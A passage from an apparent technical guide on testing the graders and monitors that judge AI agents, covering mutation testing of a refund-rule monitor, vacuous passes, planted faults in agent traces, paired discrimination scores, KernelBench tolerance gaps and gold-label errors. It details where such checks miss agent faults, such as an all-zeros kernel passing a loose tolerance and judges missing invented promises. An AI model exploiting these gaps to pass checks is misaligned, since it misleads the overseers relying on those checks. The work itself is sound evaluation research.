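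That argument may depend on facts about the traces. Replacing 1 ≤ j − i with 0 ≤ j − i changes nothing as long as each step contains one tool call, because a check and a refund can't share a step. If the shop later lets its agent make several calls in one step, the mutant is no longer equivalent. The written rule would then have to specify whether a check in the same step as the refund counts.

A surviving change can also make a real difference that isn't worth testing, such as rewording a log message. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* measured the burden of unproductive mutants and concluded that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable. Accounting for every survivor is realistic for a short monitor with a written rule, but for a large grader it makes more sense to concentrate on the lines that decide verdicts.

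### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014). They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that were identical except that one included a test exposing the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also kill more mutants.

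It did for 73% of the faults. Part of this effect came from code coverage, because a test that runs new lines tends to kill mutants on those lines whatever else it does. The better suite killed more mutants in 94% of pairs when the extra test ran new lines, but in only 59% when it didn't. The average gain also dropped from 28 mutants to 2. The mutants that matched real faults most often came from changing a comparison, changing a logical condition or deleting a statement. All three changes are easy to apply to a rule-based monitor.

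For the other 95 faults (27%), the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined each one and found that a stronger version of an existing kind of mutation would have helped in 25 cases, and a new kind in 7. They found no suitable mutation for the remaining 63, or 17.6% of all the faults. In 37 of those, the algorithm was wrong and the developer had to modify or rewrite it. In another of the 63, the program tested whether the product of two numbers was zero when it should have tested whether either number was. The two tests can differ when the multiplication overflows or rounds a tiny product to zero.

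The team also compared 35,141 automatically generated test suites and found that those that killed more mutants tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for coverage. This is good evidence for using mutation scores to compare test suites, at least for well-tested Java programs. It probably carries over to graders that are ordinary code, though the team didn't test any graders. The result isn't evidence for altering the prompt of an LLM judge.

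Another reason for caution is that Just and colleagues made their mutants from the repaired version of each program, whereas someone testing a grader has only the current version. If the grader's author forgot a clause, the tester has no statement to alter. A refund monitor with no code for partial refunds could score 100% and still miss every faulty partial refund.

### Deleting the refusals in a verifier

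Hill applied mutation testing to a program that checks packages of evidence behind published results. The program accepts a package or refuses it with a list of reasons, so it is a grader in the sense used here. Hill found 112 statements in the code that each add a reason for refusal. He disabled them one at a time and checked whether this changed the result of any of the 114 existing tests, or the program's output for a valid package or any of 16 deliberately bad ones.

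Of the 112 deletions, 75 survived, meaning that they went undetected, which gives a mutation score of 33%. Of these 75, 26 involved a single type of check on recalculated totals, mostly in a part of the program that no audit had had a reason to examine. Some of the surviving deletions may have removed statements that no input could reach, since Hill didn't initially establish whether each statement was reachable. He later found or built a case that reached almost every refusal in a newer version of the program, so unreachable code probably explains few of the survivors.

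The result for the 16 bad packages is more surprising, because Hill had written them to prove that the program could refuse. On their own, they caught only 10 of the 112 deletions, and they could not have caught more than 16, because each package can catch at most one. Deleting a refusal changes the verdict only if the package triggers no other refusal, since any other would still reject it. Adding one package for every attack that comes to mind therefore won't cover a program with 112 refusals.

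Hill then compared two ways of improving the tests. He had found four defects by hand, so he fixed them and added a bad package for each. The score went from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. The fixes had added seven refusals, of which the tests covered only two, and the tests still caught 37 of the original 112. Next, he added 75 tests, one for each refusal that had survived at the start, and the score rose to 112 of 119, or 94%.

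The comparison favours the second method partly by design, as Hill acknowledges. A test written to fail when a particular statement is removed will raise a score that counts the statements whose removal makes a test fail. Writing 75 tests also took far more work than fixing four defects. The first result is more informative because it shows that regression tests for known faults may leave the rest of a grader as untested as before.

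Hill's new tests also required the exact list of reasons for refusal, so a package couldn't pass its test by being refused for something else. This proved necessary when someone copied the project to a Windows machine with default settings, which changed the line endings, and the files no longer matched their recorded hashes. By then there were 20 bad packages. The program still refused all of them, so tests that checked only for refusal would have passed, but 14 no longer produced the refusal they were meant to demonstrate.

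The score eventually reached 143 of 143, after Hill excluded three refusals he judged unreachable. It had reached 100% once before, then dropped to 97% when he added a new type of check with twelve refusals, some of them untested. A mutation score is therefore out of date as soon as someone extends the grader. Hill now runs the procedure automatically after every change and rejects any version that scores below 99%. Running the 143 mutants took under six minutes on a laptop-class processor.

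The number of mutants, which is the denominator of the score, needs checking too. When Hill merged four refusals into one shared function as an experiment, the number of mutants dropped from 143 to 140. Deleting the shared statement disabled all four refusals at once, which is much easier to notice than losing one, so the score could have risen while the tests got weaker. He has since made the script stop if the number of mutants differs from a recorded value.

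Seven times during the study, Hill's tools reported success while measuring nothing. One script reported that the program had refused all 16 bad packages, but the program had never started, and the script had counted the startup error as a refusal. In another case, an automated job downloaded extra test data but looked for it in the wrong folder, so it silently skipped the tests that needed the data. The most misleading failure was a mutation score of 119 out of 119. Two tests were already failing before Hill altered anything, so the script counted every mutant as killed. After this mistake, he added the baseline check, which is the first step of the procedure above.

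The program still had faults after it reached a genuine 100%. The outside engineer whose audit had started the project found another package that the program wrongly accepted. The program had no refusal for that case, so there had been nothing to delete. Of the four defects that Hill had found by hand, three involved refusals that were among the survivors, so the mutation run pointed to the right places. The fourth was a missing check, which the run could not reveal for the same reason.

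This study covers one program, and the same person wrote the program, the tests and the measuring tools and chose the mutations, so the figure of 75 out of 112 is not an estimate for graders in general. The ceiling on the 16 bad packages applies more widely because it follows from how a yes-or-no test works.

### Passes that examined nothing

The defect that led to Hill's study was a vacuous pass, which is a pass the grader returns without examining anything. The refund monitor could develop the same fault even if its code didn't change. If the shop renamed its refund function and the monitor still looked for the old name, it would find no refunds and pass every new trace. The stored gold traces contain the old name, so the monitor would still match all their labels.

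Hill also cites a published case in cosign, a tool that checks signed statements about software. When a user asked it to verify a statement of a particular type, it could report success even if no statement of that type existed, as long as some other statement carried a valid signature.

Vacuous passes were already a concern in model checking, where software proves that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every possible execution. Suppose the specification says that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system that never makes a request satisfies it, although the designer presumably expected requests. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, cite Beer and colleagues, who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification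 or the assumed environment.

These passes are easy to overlook because most tools report less about a pass than about a violation. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) explains that a model checker that finds a violation can show an execution in which it occurs, but most tools give no further information when a check passes.

The usual check for vacuity is a kind of mutation in which the tester makes part of the specification as demanding as possible and sees whether the system still passes. In the example, replacing "grant" with something that is never true gives a specification that allows no requests. A system without requests still passes, so the part about grants did not affect the original result.

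Ball and Kupferman extend the idea to testing. A set of tests passes vacuously if it would also pass a stricter specification. For a monitor, they remove one of the transitions that let it continue without reporting a violation. If every test still passes, none of them depended on that transition. Either the tests need another case, or the system can never produce the behaviour that the transition allows, which suggests a mistake in the system or the specification. They add that tests can run every line of a system and still leave parts of its specification unused. Similarly, traces that include every tool an agent has may never reach some clause of the grader's rule.

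Certora's verification software for blockchain programs includes a simpler check. The software adds an assertion that is always false to the end of each rule. The altered rule should fail, and if it passes, no input ever reached the end. The equivalent for the refund monitor is a mutant that flags every refund it examines. Traces 1 and 2 change from "pass" to "fail", so the monitor did compare something when it originally passed them. A conversation about opening hours still passes, because the monitor had nothing to compare.

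This mutant is also useful on real traffic. If 90% of runs contain no refund, about 90% should pass even with the altered monitor. A sudden rise to 100% would suggest that the monitor has stopped recognising refunds, perhaps because someone renamed a function. Certora warns that its check is useful but not a good measure of coverage. The check shows that something reached the comparison, but a monitor with a four-step window would give the same result.

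### Altering a rubric or a judge's prompt

With an LLM judge, the tester alters the instructions. Suppose a judge's prompt states the refund rule in words and lets it answer "Unknown".

| Change to the prompt | Gold trace that should notice |
|---|---|
| "At most three steps" becomes "at most four steps" | Trace 3 |
| Delete "of the same order" | Trace 4 |
| Replace "before the refund" with "before or after the refund" | Trace 5 |
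| Replace "every refund" with "the first refund" | Trace 6 |
| Remove the option to answer "Unknown" | A trace that lacks the evidence to decide |

For a rubric, the tester can also delete a criterion, change its weight or move the threshold for passing. The comparison should cover the verdict on each criterion as well as the total. Another useful mutant removes only the trace from the judge's prompt. If the judge still matches most of the gold labels, something other than the agent's actions reveals the labels, such as the task description.

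A surviving prompt mutant is harder to interpret than a surviving code mutant. If someone deletes "of the same order", the judge may still fail trace 4, even though the gold set contains the right case. The judge may apply this rule without the phrase, since a check of order A doesn't obviously justify a refund of order B, or it may not have been following the phrase at all. To distinguish these, the tester can reverse the instruction and state that a check of any order is enough. If the judge still fails trace 4, it isn't following that part of the prompt.

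The tester should also make some changes that ought to have no effect, such as reordering the criteria or replacing a word with a synonym. If these consistently change verdicts, the judge depends on wording that has nothing to do with the rule, and the kills from other mutants are less meaningful. There is little evidence on how well prompt mutants predict a judge's real faults. Hill describes a 2026 study by Delcourt and colleagues that tested LLM judges with mutants, but it altered the material being judged, not the judges' prompts.

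### Why a varying judge needs repeated runs

Counting a mutant as killed when one verdict changes is reliable only if the unaltered grader always returns the same verdict on a given trace. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on each trace 95% of the time. Two runs on the same trace then disagree with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. With 40 gold traces, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.905⁴⁰, or about 98%. An exact copy of the judge would almost always count as a killed mutant, and the mutation score would be close to 100% whatever the gold traces contained.

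Running each version five times per trace and taking the majority verdict reduces the problem. The majority differs from the usual verdict only if at least three of the five runs do, which happens about 0.12% of the time. The chance that an exact copy counts as killed falls to about 9%. For 20 mutants and 40 traces, this takes 4,200 calls to the judge, including those for the original. The percentages assume that the runs are independent and that every trace is equally stable.

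The judge's verdicts are more stable on some real traces than on others, so the tester should include a few exact copies of the judge among the mutants and treat them the same way. If the copies are often "killed", the criterion for a kill is too loose. A stricter criterion compares how often each version flags a trace. If the original flags trace 3 in ten runs out of ten and the mutant flags it in only two, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop from ten to seven could easily be chance, especially when the tester compares many mutants on many traces and looks for the largest difference.

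Just and colleagues handled a similar problem by removing unstable tests from their generated suites until each suite had passed five times in a row. That works for software with plenty of tests but suits a judge less well. A trace with a 5% chance of an unusual verdict would still get through five runs 77% of the time. Removing unstable traces would also discard many of the difficult cases, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. It's better to keep them and report how often the judge changes its verdict. If the unaltered judge splits about evenly on a trace, that trace can't reliably kill a mutant, and the tester should check whether the rule is clear enough to decide it.

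## Planting known faults to see what the grader misses

Unlike mutation testing, planting faults can reveal a clause of the written rule that the grader's author forgot. The tester takes a trace that should pass, makes one change that breaks the rule, and checks whether the unchanged grader flags it. For example, the tester might delete the eligibility check before a legal partial refund. If the grader has no code for partial refunds, it will still pass the trace, which reveals the omission.

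Because the change determines the label, a tester with clean traces and a few editing rules can produce hundreds of labelled faults with little effort. Several papers that use this method call the altered traces or programs "mutants", a word also used for altered graders.

### A support desk with six kinds of fault

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk for this purpose. An agent with seven tools handles refund requests under a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, and then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case. Its reply may state only what the records support. The requests cover six scenarios, including full-price refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, and orders that the shop has already refunded. An automatic test confirms that a fixed script handles every request correctly.

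The desk doesn't enforce the procedure. Its refund function pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment system might. If the desk blocked such refunds, we couldn't test whether a grader catches a correct refund issued without the required check.

To plant a fault, the software changes one step in the script's list of calls and replays the list in a fresh copy of the desk. The replay keeps the rest of the trace consistent with the change. If someone only replaced a product code in the trace's text with an invented one, the desk's original answer would still describe the real product, and a judge could detect that contradiction instead of the fault. Of the 400 traces in the finished set, 100 are clean and each type of fault appears in 50.

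Mohammadi first tested Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, as a judge given only the request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault don't change the reply, so for those the judge received the same text as for the clean run. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

### Paired discrimination

The judge hadn't detected those faults, since it flagged the clean runs they came from just as often. Recall, or sensitivity, can't distinguish detecting faults from flagging faulty and clean runs alike. Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, the share of planted faults that the grader flags minus the share of the corresponding clean runs that it flags.

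One planted fault adds an invented promise to the reply. The judge flagged 25 of the 50 traces with such a promise and 17 of their 50 clean parents, so its paired discrimination is 0.50 − 0.34 = +0.16. When the agent stopped early, the judge flagged all 50 faulty traces and 17 parents, which gives +0.66. When the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy, the judge flagged 17 faulty traces and the clean parents of those 17, which gives 0.

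The same number comes from counting pairs:

Δ = (b − c) / n.

Here b is the number of pairs in which the grader flags only the faulty trace, c is the number in which it flags only the clean parent, and n is the number of pairs. For the invented promises, b is 10, c is 2 and n is 50. Pairs with two identical verdicts don't affect the difference. A grader that flags every faulty trace and no clean parent scores +1, and one that ignores the fault scores 0, even if it flags every trace.

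| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0.34 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 0.34 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 0.74 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 0.76 | 0 | +1.00 |
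| Stops before acting on the request | Yes | 1.00 | +0.66 | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0.50 | +0.16 | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge had higher recall on improper refunds than on wrong lookups because of where the software had placed the faults, not because it was better at catching improper refunds. Among the clean runs, the judge flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 already refunded orders, but none of the other 50. A wrong lookup can occur in any scenario, but an improper refund can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge flags those scenarios most often even when the run is clean.

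For the same reason, subtracting the overall false-alarm rate isn't enough. The judge flagged 61% of all faults and 33% of all clean runs, a difference of 0.28. Paired discrimination was only +0.16, because the planted faults were concentrated in scenarios where the judge often flags clean runs.

Separating serious faults from minor ones doesn't solve the problem either. Recall was 84% for faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% for faults that left the outcome intact, which makes the judge seem to catch the faults that matter most. After pairing, however, the figures were +0.39 for the serious faults and +0.05 for the minor ones, and all the remaining discrimination came from the two fault types that change the reply.

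Recall was also less stable. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four invisible fault types fell to between 20% and 26%. The number of flagged clean runs fell from 33 to 23, and paired discrimination was still zero.

### A judge that reads every step

The same 14B model did much better when given the whole trace and instructed to check each step against the procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, though 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%.

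This comparison changed both what the judge read and what it was told to assess, so a further experiment separated them. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply had a paired discrimination of +0.69 on the faults that don't change the reply. It caught every improper refund, 32 of the 50 invented product codes and only 6 of the 50 wrong lookups. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply scored about zero on the same faults. This model needed to see the steps to detect these faults, and the instruction to check each step helped mainly with the wrong lookups and invented codes.

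Reading the steps didn't help with the invented promises, which every judge could see in the reply. The step-checking judge caught only 9 of 50. The planted promises used four fixed sentences, and the judge flagged the one about an apology voucher all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 traces. In one trace, the reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the records showed no cancellation. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Four sentences are too few to give a good estimate of how often this model would miss other false promises. Still, a grader that checks an agent's actions may not check what the agent claims, so a separate test of the reply would be sensible.

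Taking the majority verdict of three runs tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The voting judge missed 42 of the 50 promises. Voting only helps when the runs make different errors, and on 32 of those 42, none of the three runs had flagged the trace.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the same traces and the same instruction to check each step. It flagged 397 of the 400, including all 100 clean runs. Its recall was 99%, compared with 86% for the 14B judge, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85. A grader that flagged every trace would get about the same F1 score, because three-quarters of the traces are faulty. The smaller model's paired discrimination was zero or slightly negative for every type of fault. The experiment used only one prompt, so it can't show whether the model or the instructions caused this failure.

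Evaluations should also report results for each type of fault, because an overall catch rate doesn't show which types the grader misses. Mohammadi's rule-based checker caught two-thirds of the faults overall. It caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, because none of its eight rules covered them. Someone who knows this can write the missing rules.

### Harmless edits as controls

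Grading the clean parents, the traces as they were before the faults were planted, shows how often the grader flags a trace without the fault. To tell whether the grader reacted to the fault itself or to some side effect of editing, the tester also needs to grade traces with edits that shouldn't change the verdict.

Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, included such controls in a test of four LLM judges. They started with 134 programs that a programming contest had accepted. In each altered copy they introduced one defect of the kind that contests are designed to catch:

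- a 64-bit integer became a 32-bit one, which fails only for large values
- "less than or equal" became "less than", or the reverse
- a loop stopped one round too early
- an addition became a subtraction

This gave 348 defective programs. The 207 controls contained either an extra comment or a change from `i++` to `++i` in a loop header, where the two do the same thing.

The judges estimated the probability that the contest would accept each program. Amin and colleagues counted it as a reaction when a judge's estimate fell more than 0.05 below its estimate for the original program.

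| Judge | Reacted to defects | Reacted to harmless edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 113 of 144 (78.5%) | 11 of 92 (12.0%) | 66.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 225 of 296 (76.0%) | 27 of 180 (15.0%) | 61.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 137 of 200 (68.5%) | 1 of 129 (0.8%) | 67.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 of 287 (56.1%) | 14 of 179 (7.8%) | 48.3 points |

Claude ranks third on defects alone, but it is level with GPT-5.2 after subtracting reactions to harmless edits, because Claude almost never reacted to them. DeepSeek reacted to about one harmless edit in seven. Some of these reactions may have been random variation, since the judges sometimes changed their estimates even when a contestant had resubmitted an identical program. Including a few exact copies among the controls would measure that variation directly.

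The denominators differ because Amin and colleagues counted only programs whose unaltered version the judge had rated at 0.5 or higher. Without this filter, a judge could get credit for giving a defective program a low score when it had already scored the unaltered version low. But the filter also removes many of a judge's mistakes from the results. GPT-5.2 had rated 75 of the 134 accepted programs below 0.5, so its good result applies only to the other 59. A report that uses such a filter should also include the number of unaltered originals the grader rejected.

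The same kind of control works for traces. For the refund rule, a tester could change the customer's name throughout a clean trace or add a delivery lookup after the refund. But adding a lookup between the check and the refund could push the check outside the three-step limit, and the trace would then break the rule.

### Faults hidden by a tolerance

Planted faults are just as useful for testing graders that are ordinary code. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested the official check of KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor and performs a calculation, such as adding up the rows of a table. The check runs a kernel on a few random inputs and compares the output with a reference. Developers also use the check's results as rewards in training.

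For 188 problems, the team took kernels that a language model had written and that passed an automatic comparison with the official reference. It planted faults in them with automatic editing rules. The results cover 7,384 faults, each exposed by at least one valid input. The official check, which uses five random inputs per problem, missed 1,248 (16.9%). The published breakdown by type covers all but 22 of the faults.

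| Type of fault | Number | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | A plus becomes a minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Two axes of a table are swapped |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | A tie is broken in the wrong way |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | A check for the end of the data is missing |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% | Parallel threads no longer wait for each other |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | Running totals have too few digits |

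The 16.9% miss rate depends heavily on the mix of fault types. Nearly half of the faults are arithmetic, because kernels contain many plus and times signs that a rule can alter. Weighting the six types equally would give a miss rate of about 28%. Neither figure predicts how many faults the check would miss in kernels written by a model, which would have their own mix of faults.

Most of the missed precision faults come from the tolerance. Computers round fractions, so two correct kernels rarely produce identical outputs, and the check has to allow a small difference. It accepts a value if

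|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

The fixed allowance of 0.01 is small next to an output of 10, but some outputs are much smaller than 0.01. One problem uses softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 entries, so the average share is about 0.0000025. The allowance is about 4,000 times as large, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

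More random inputs of the same kind wouldn't make the shares any larger, and they would leave other faults hidden too. For many problems, all the official inputs lie between 0 and 1. A common step in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero, and deleting this step changes nothing when no input is negative. Boundary faults often stay hidden because the official data sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for a leftover block never runs.

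Du and colleagues also measured how much KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark, improved detection. It adds four more sets of inputs and a tighter tolerance, which raised the detection rate by 4.0 and 4.5 percentage points respectively, for a total of 8.5. The added inputs only multiply the original numbers by a constant, so they can't expose faults that depend on the size of the data. Choosing inputs according to the faults they expose worked much better. Two chosen inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults the team hadn't used to choose them.

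### Why harsher inputs can reject correct work

More extreme test inputs, an obvious response to missed faults, can make a correct kernel fail because rounding errors depend on the order in which a kernel adds its numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A kernel that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order therefore returns 0, while one that adds the two large numbers first returns 1. Neither kernel has a programming error, but their results differ by 50 times the allowance of 0.02 for a reference value of 1.

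Large numbers with opposite signs cause the trouble. Their rounding errors are large, but the numbers cancel, so the output and the allowance are small. Du and colleagues found that, in a sum of 4,096 terms, multiplying inputs of mixed sign by 300 was enough to make the check reject a correct kernel. Much larger inputs didn't cause a false rejection when they all had the same sign, because the output and the allowance grew with them.

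The team reconstructed another published method, which tests kernels with random inputs over a very wide range of sizes. The reconstruction rejected correct kernels 107 times, but the original code wasn't available, so the original method's count may differ. In an early version of the audit, the team also guessed the inputs of KernelBench-Verified wrongly, which made correct kernels fail. Running the correct kernels exposed both problems, which is another reason to keep clean parents and grade them under every new test.

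For two of the benchmark's problems, which involve whole neural networks, the official reference differed from a more precise version of itself by more than the tolerance. For those problems, the check can't give a meaningful verdict on any 32-bit kernel, whatever input is used.

### Proving that each fault can be detected

If a planted change is harmless, a grader that passes the trace is right, but the tester will record a miss. Du and colleagues avoided this by requiring, for every fault, an input on which the correct kernel passes and the altered one fails. They found no such input for 869 altered kernels and left those kernels out. Counting them as misses would have raised the miss rate from 16.9% to 25.7%.

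Some of the 869 that were excluded may contain real faults that comparing outputs can't reveal, such as writing to an unused part of memory. The result also depends on how hard the team searched for witnesses. The team found witnesses for 431 faults only after a language model designed special inputs. Without that extra search, the measured miss rate would have been about 12%. It is therefore best to publish both rates and describe the search.

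Challen and Nordick (2025), in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders*, describe software that grades exercises in a large introductory programming course by comparing a student's program with the teacher's solution on random inputs. To decide how many inputs an exercise needs, the software plants small faults in the teacher's solution and adds inputs until it has exposed them all. An exercise about whether three numbers are in increasing order needed 21 inputs to expose nine faulty versions.

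If a faulty version survives, the software shows it to the teacher. Sometimes the change is harmless, like an equivalent mutant of a grader, and the teacher can tell the software to ignore it. In other cases the test inputs are inadequate. For example, one exercise is to check whether a number is 88 or 888. Random integers will almost never match either value, so the teacher has to add both. Only a person can tell which explanation applies, but the software leaves only a few cases to check.

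With a trace, the reason recorded with the gold label serves as the witness. The tester should also record whether the fault is visible in what the grader receives. Mohammadi's judge saw only the reply, so it couldn't have found four of the six fault types however much it reasoned. Those misses are a reason to give the judge more of the trace, not to rewrite its prompt. Amin and colleagues were less certain of their labels because they couldn't run the altered programs on the contest's hidden tests. For 35 of the 348 defects, the edit was in a condition that might never matter within the problem's limits.

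### Deciding whether the judge found the fault

A grader's pass-or-fail verdict can be right for the wrong reason. The step-checking judge in Mohammadi's study flagged 257 of the 300 faults but named the wrong type of fault for 74 of those. Some of these mistakes were reasonable, since a lookup for an invented product is also a call to the wrong tool. If the judge's explanation determines which team receives the case, the tester has to score it separately from the verdict.

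Judges that list problems in free text are harder to score, because someone has to decide whether any item on the list refers to the planted fault. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) automated this decision in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*. They used class diagrams, which show the main concepts in planned software and how they relate, along with a written description of the software. They altered the diagrams in 11 ways, such as removing a class or reversing a relationship, to produce 547 faulty diagrams. Six judge configurations, combining three language models with two prompts, then listed the problems in each faulty diagram.

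A program compared each reported problem with a short description of the planted fault and counted the fault as found if the two sentences were similar enough. By this measure the judges found 82.4% of the faults. They found 97.8% of the attributes that belonged to an entirely different subject but only 62.3% of the missing attributes, so omissions are apparently harder to notice than misplaced details.

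The comparison program is itself a grader and can be wrong. On 209 judgements that people had labelled, 86% of the matches it reported were real, and it found 95% of the real matches. The team used those same judgements to choose the similarity threshold, so both figures may be slightly too high. The judgements also all came from one model, GPT-5 mini, and the program may be less accurate on another model's wording.

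A judge can also raise its score by reporting more complaints. Suppose each irrelevant complaint has a 5% chance of resembling the description of the planted fault. A judge that lists 20 such complaints would get credit 64% of the time without finding the fault. GPT-5 mini may have benefited from this. It found 86.6% of the planted faults, almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex at 87.1%. But when people reviewed the judges' complaints about unaltered diagrams, they considered only 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

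Unaltered diagrams would help here too. The tester can run the judge on the unaltered version of each diagram and compare its complaints with the description of the fault planted in the altered version. Any match is accidental, because the unaltered diagram doesn't contain that fault. Subtracting the rate of accidental matches from the detection rate gives a paired score. Delcourt and colleagues don't adjust their detection rate this way, although their manual review covers part of the same problem.

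They also tested whether planted faults and manual review rank judges similarly. The two methods ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of configurations the same way, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance. This is modest evidence, because the manual ranking rests on only ten diagrams and two reviewers initially agreed on just 65% of the complaints. The results were more encouraging in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, where Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) used a language model to deliberately degrade real texts and ranked evaluation metrics by how well they handled the degraded texts. For question answering in several languages, those rankings correlated above 0.9 with rankings based on human judgement. Planted faults are probably good enough for a first choice between graders, even when the exact detection rates are unreliable.

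### How an agent's own faults differ

A planted fault breaks one rule at one step, whereas an agent that makes a real mistake often makes others as a result. Research on ordinary software has found that planted faults resemble many real ones but not all, and there is much less evidence on agents so far.

Mohammadi let the 14B model act as the agent in 60 cases to see what would go wrong. The rule-based checker and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. When Mohammadi reran the step-checking judge with the newer software, it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 real ones. The planted runs ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request, which makes the fault fairly obvious. In the seven real ones the judge missed, the agent did nothing after looking up the order except write a reply that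 read as if the request had been resolved. The numbers are small, and the same model was both agent and judge, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the planted faults overstate how well the judge catches real early stops.

The clean runs in which faults are planted can also be unrealistic. After the main experiment, Mohammadi wrote an extra rule that requires the script's exact order of calls. The rule caught all 50 wrong lookups, and it raised no false alarms on the clean runs because they all came from that script. On the real agent's runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that the original checker had passed. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had escalated the case more than once, and in some it had skipped the eligibility check before escalating.

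Du and colleagues made a similar check on their GPU faults. They asked a language model to write optimised kernels for 60 problems without telling it about their types of fault. Three kernels were wrong. One didn't compile, and the other two had faults of the types that the team had planted. Two faults are too few to show that the list of types is complete, and the team notes that its rules can't produce faults in some advanced techniques that fast kernels use.

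Detecting planted faults is also a different skill from judging real work. In the study by Amin and colleagues, DeepSeek was clearly the best of the four judges at telling accepted contest entries from rejected ones, although it reacted to more harmless edits than any other judge. Claude almost never reacted to harmless edits but had the lowest score on the real entries.

Testers can make planted faults more like real ones by modelling them on real failures. After seeing the agent stop early, for example, a tester could add traces that end with a confident but unfounded resolution. The clean parents should also include successful runs by real agents, with their repeated calls and detours, once someone has checked by hand that the runs comply with the rule.

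## Finding errors in hand-derived verdicts

Every test so far relies on the gold labels being correct. Even the test with planted faults depends on someone confirming by hand that the parent is clean. People make mistakes when they derive verdicts by hand, and the way to find and repair a mistake depends on its kind.

### Kinds of derivation error

| Kind of error | Example under the refund rule | Repair |
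|---|---|---|
| Trace misread | The labeller takes a delivery lookup for an eligibility check | Correct the label |
| Rule misapplied | The labeller accepts a check of order B for a refund of order A | Correct the label |
| Rule ambiguous | "Three steps earlier" may or may not count both end steps | Rewrite the rule and rederive the affected labels |
| Reference answer wrong | The price list that the labeller consults has the wrong refund amount | Correct the reference and every label that relied on it |
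| Label on the wrong version | The shop cuts the limit from four steps to three, and trace 3 keeps its old "pass" | Rederive the labels under the current rule |

A misread trace or a misapplied rule usually spoils one label. The other kinds of error can spoil many, because many labels can rely on the same faulty sentence, reference or version.

### A refund counted two ways

These kinds can be hard to tell apart. In trace 2, the agent checks order A at step 1 and refunds it at step 4. Suppose a labeller has only the shop's original sentence, which allows a refund if the agent checked eligibility "at most three steps earlier". The labeller counts steps 1 through 4, gets four, and writes "fail". The grader subtracts 1 from 4, gets three, and returns "pass".

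Subtraction is the more natural reading of "earlier", but counting both ends is defensible. A conference from Monday to Thursday lasts four days, while the hotel charges for three nights. The dispute therefore comes from an unclear rule, and the shop has to decide which count it meant. The new wording should include an example, such as "a check at step 1 covers a refund at step 4 but not at step 5".

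If the labeller had used the rewritten rule, with its condition 1 ≤ j − i ≤ 3, the same count would be a mistake, and only the label would need correcting. The record of a dispute should therefore include the exact text the labeller worked from.

If the wrong label stayed in place, a team that trusted the labels would change its correct monitor into a faulty one. Counting both ends means applying the condition 1 ≤ j − i < 3, which is one of the six mutants of the refund monitor. Among the five original traces, only trace 2 gets a different verdict under that condition. With trace 2 still labelled "fail", the correct monitor would match four of the five labels and the mutant would match all five.

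### When the stored reference is wrong

Many labellers and graders rely on a stored reference, such as an expected answer or a list of the tool calls a correct run should make. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined such lists for agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In 360 of 945 verifiable tasks (38%), the stored calls contradicted the query the agent received. Gurram posted the preprint in April 2026 and reported this finding in a later revision.

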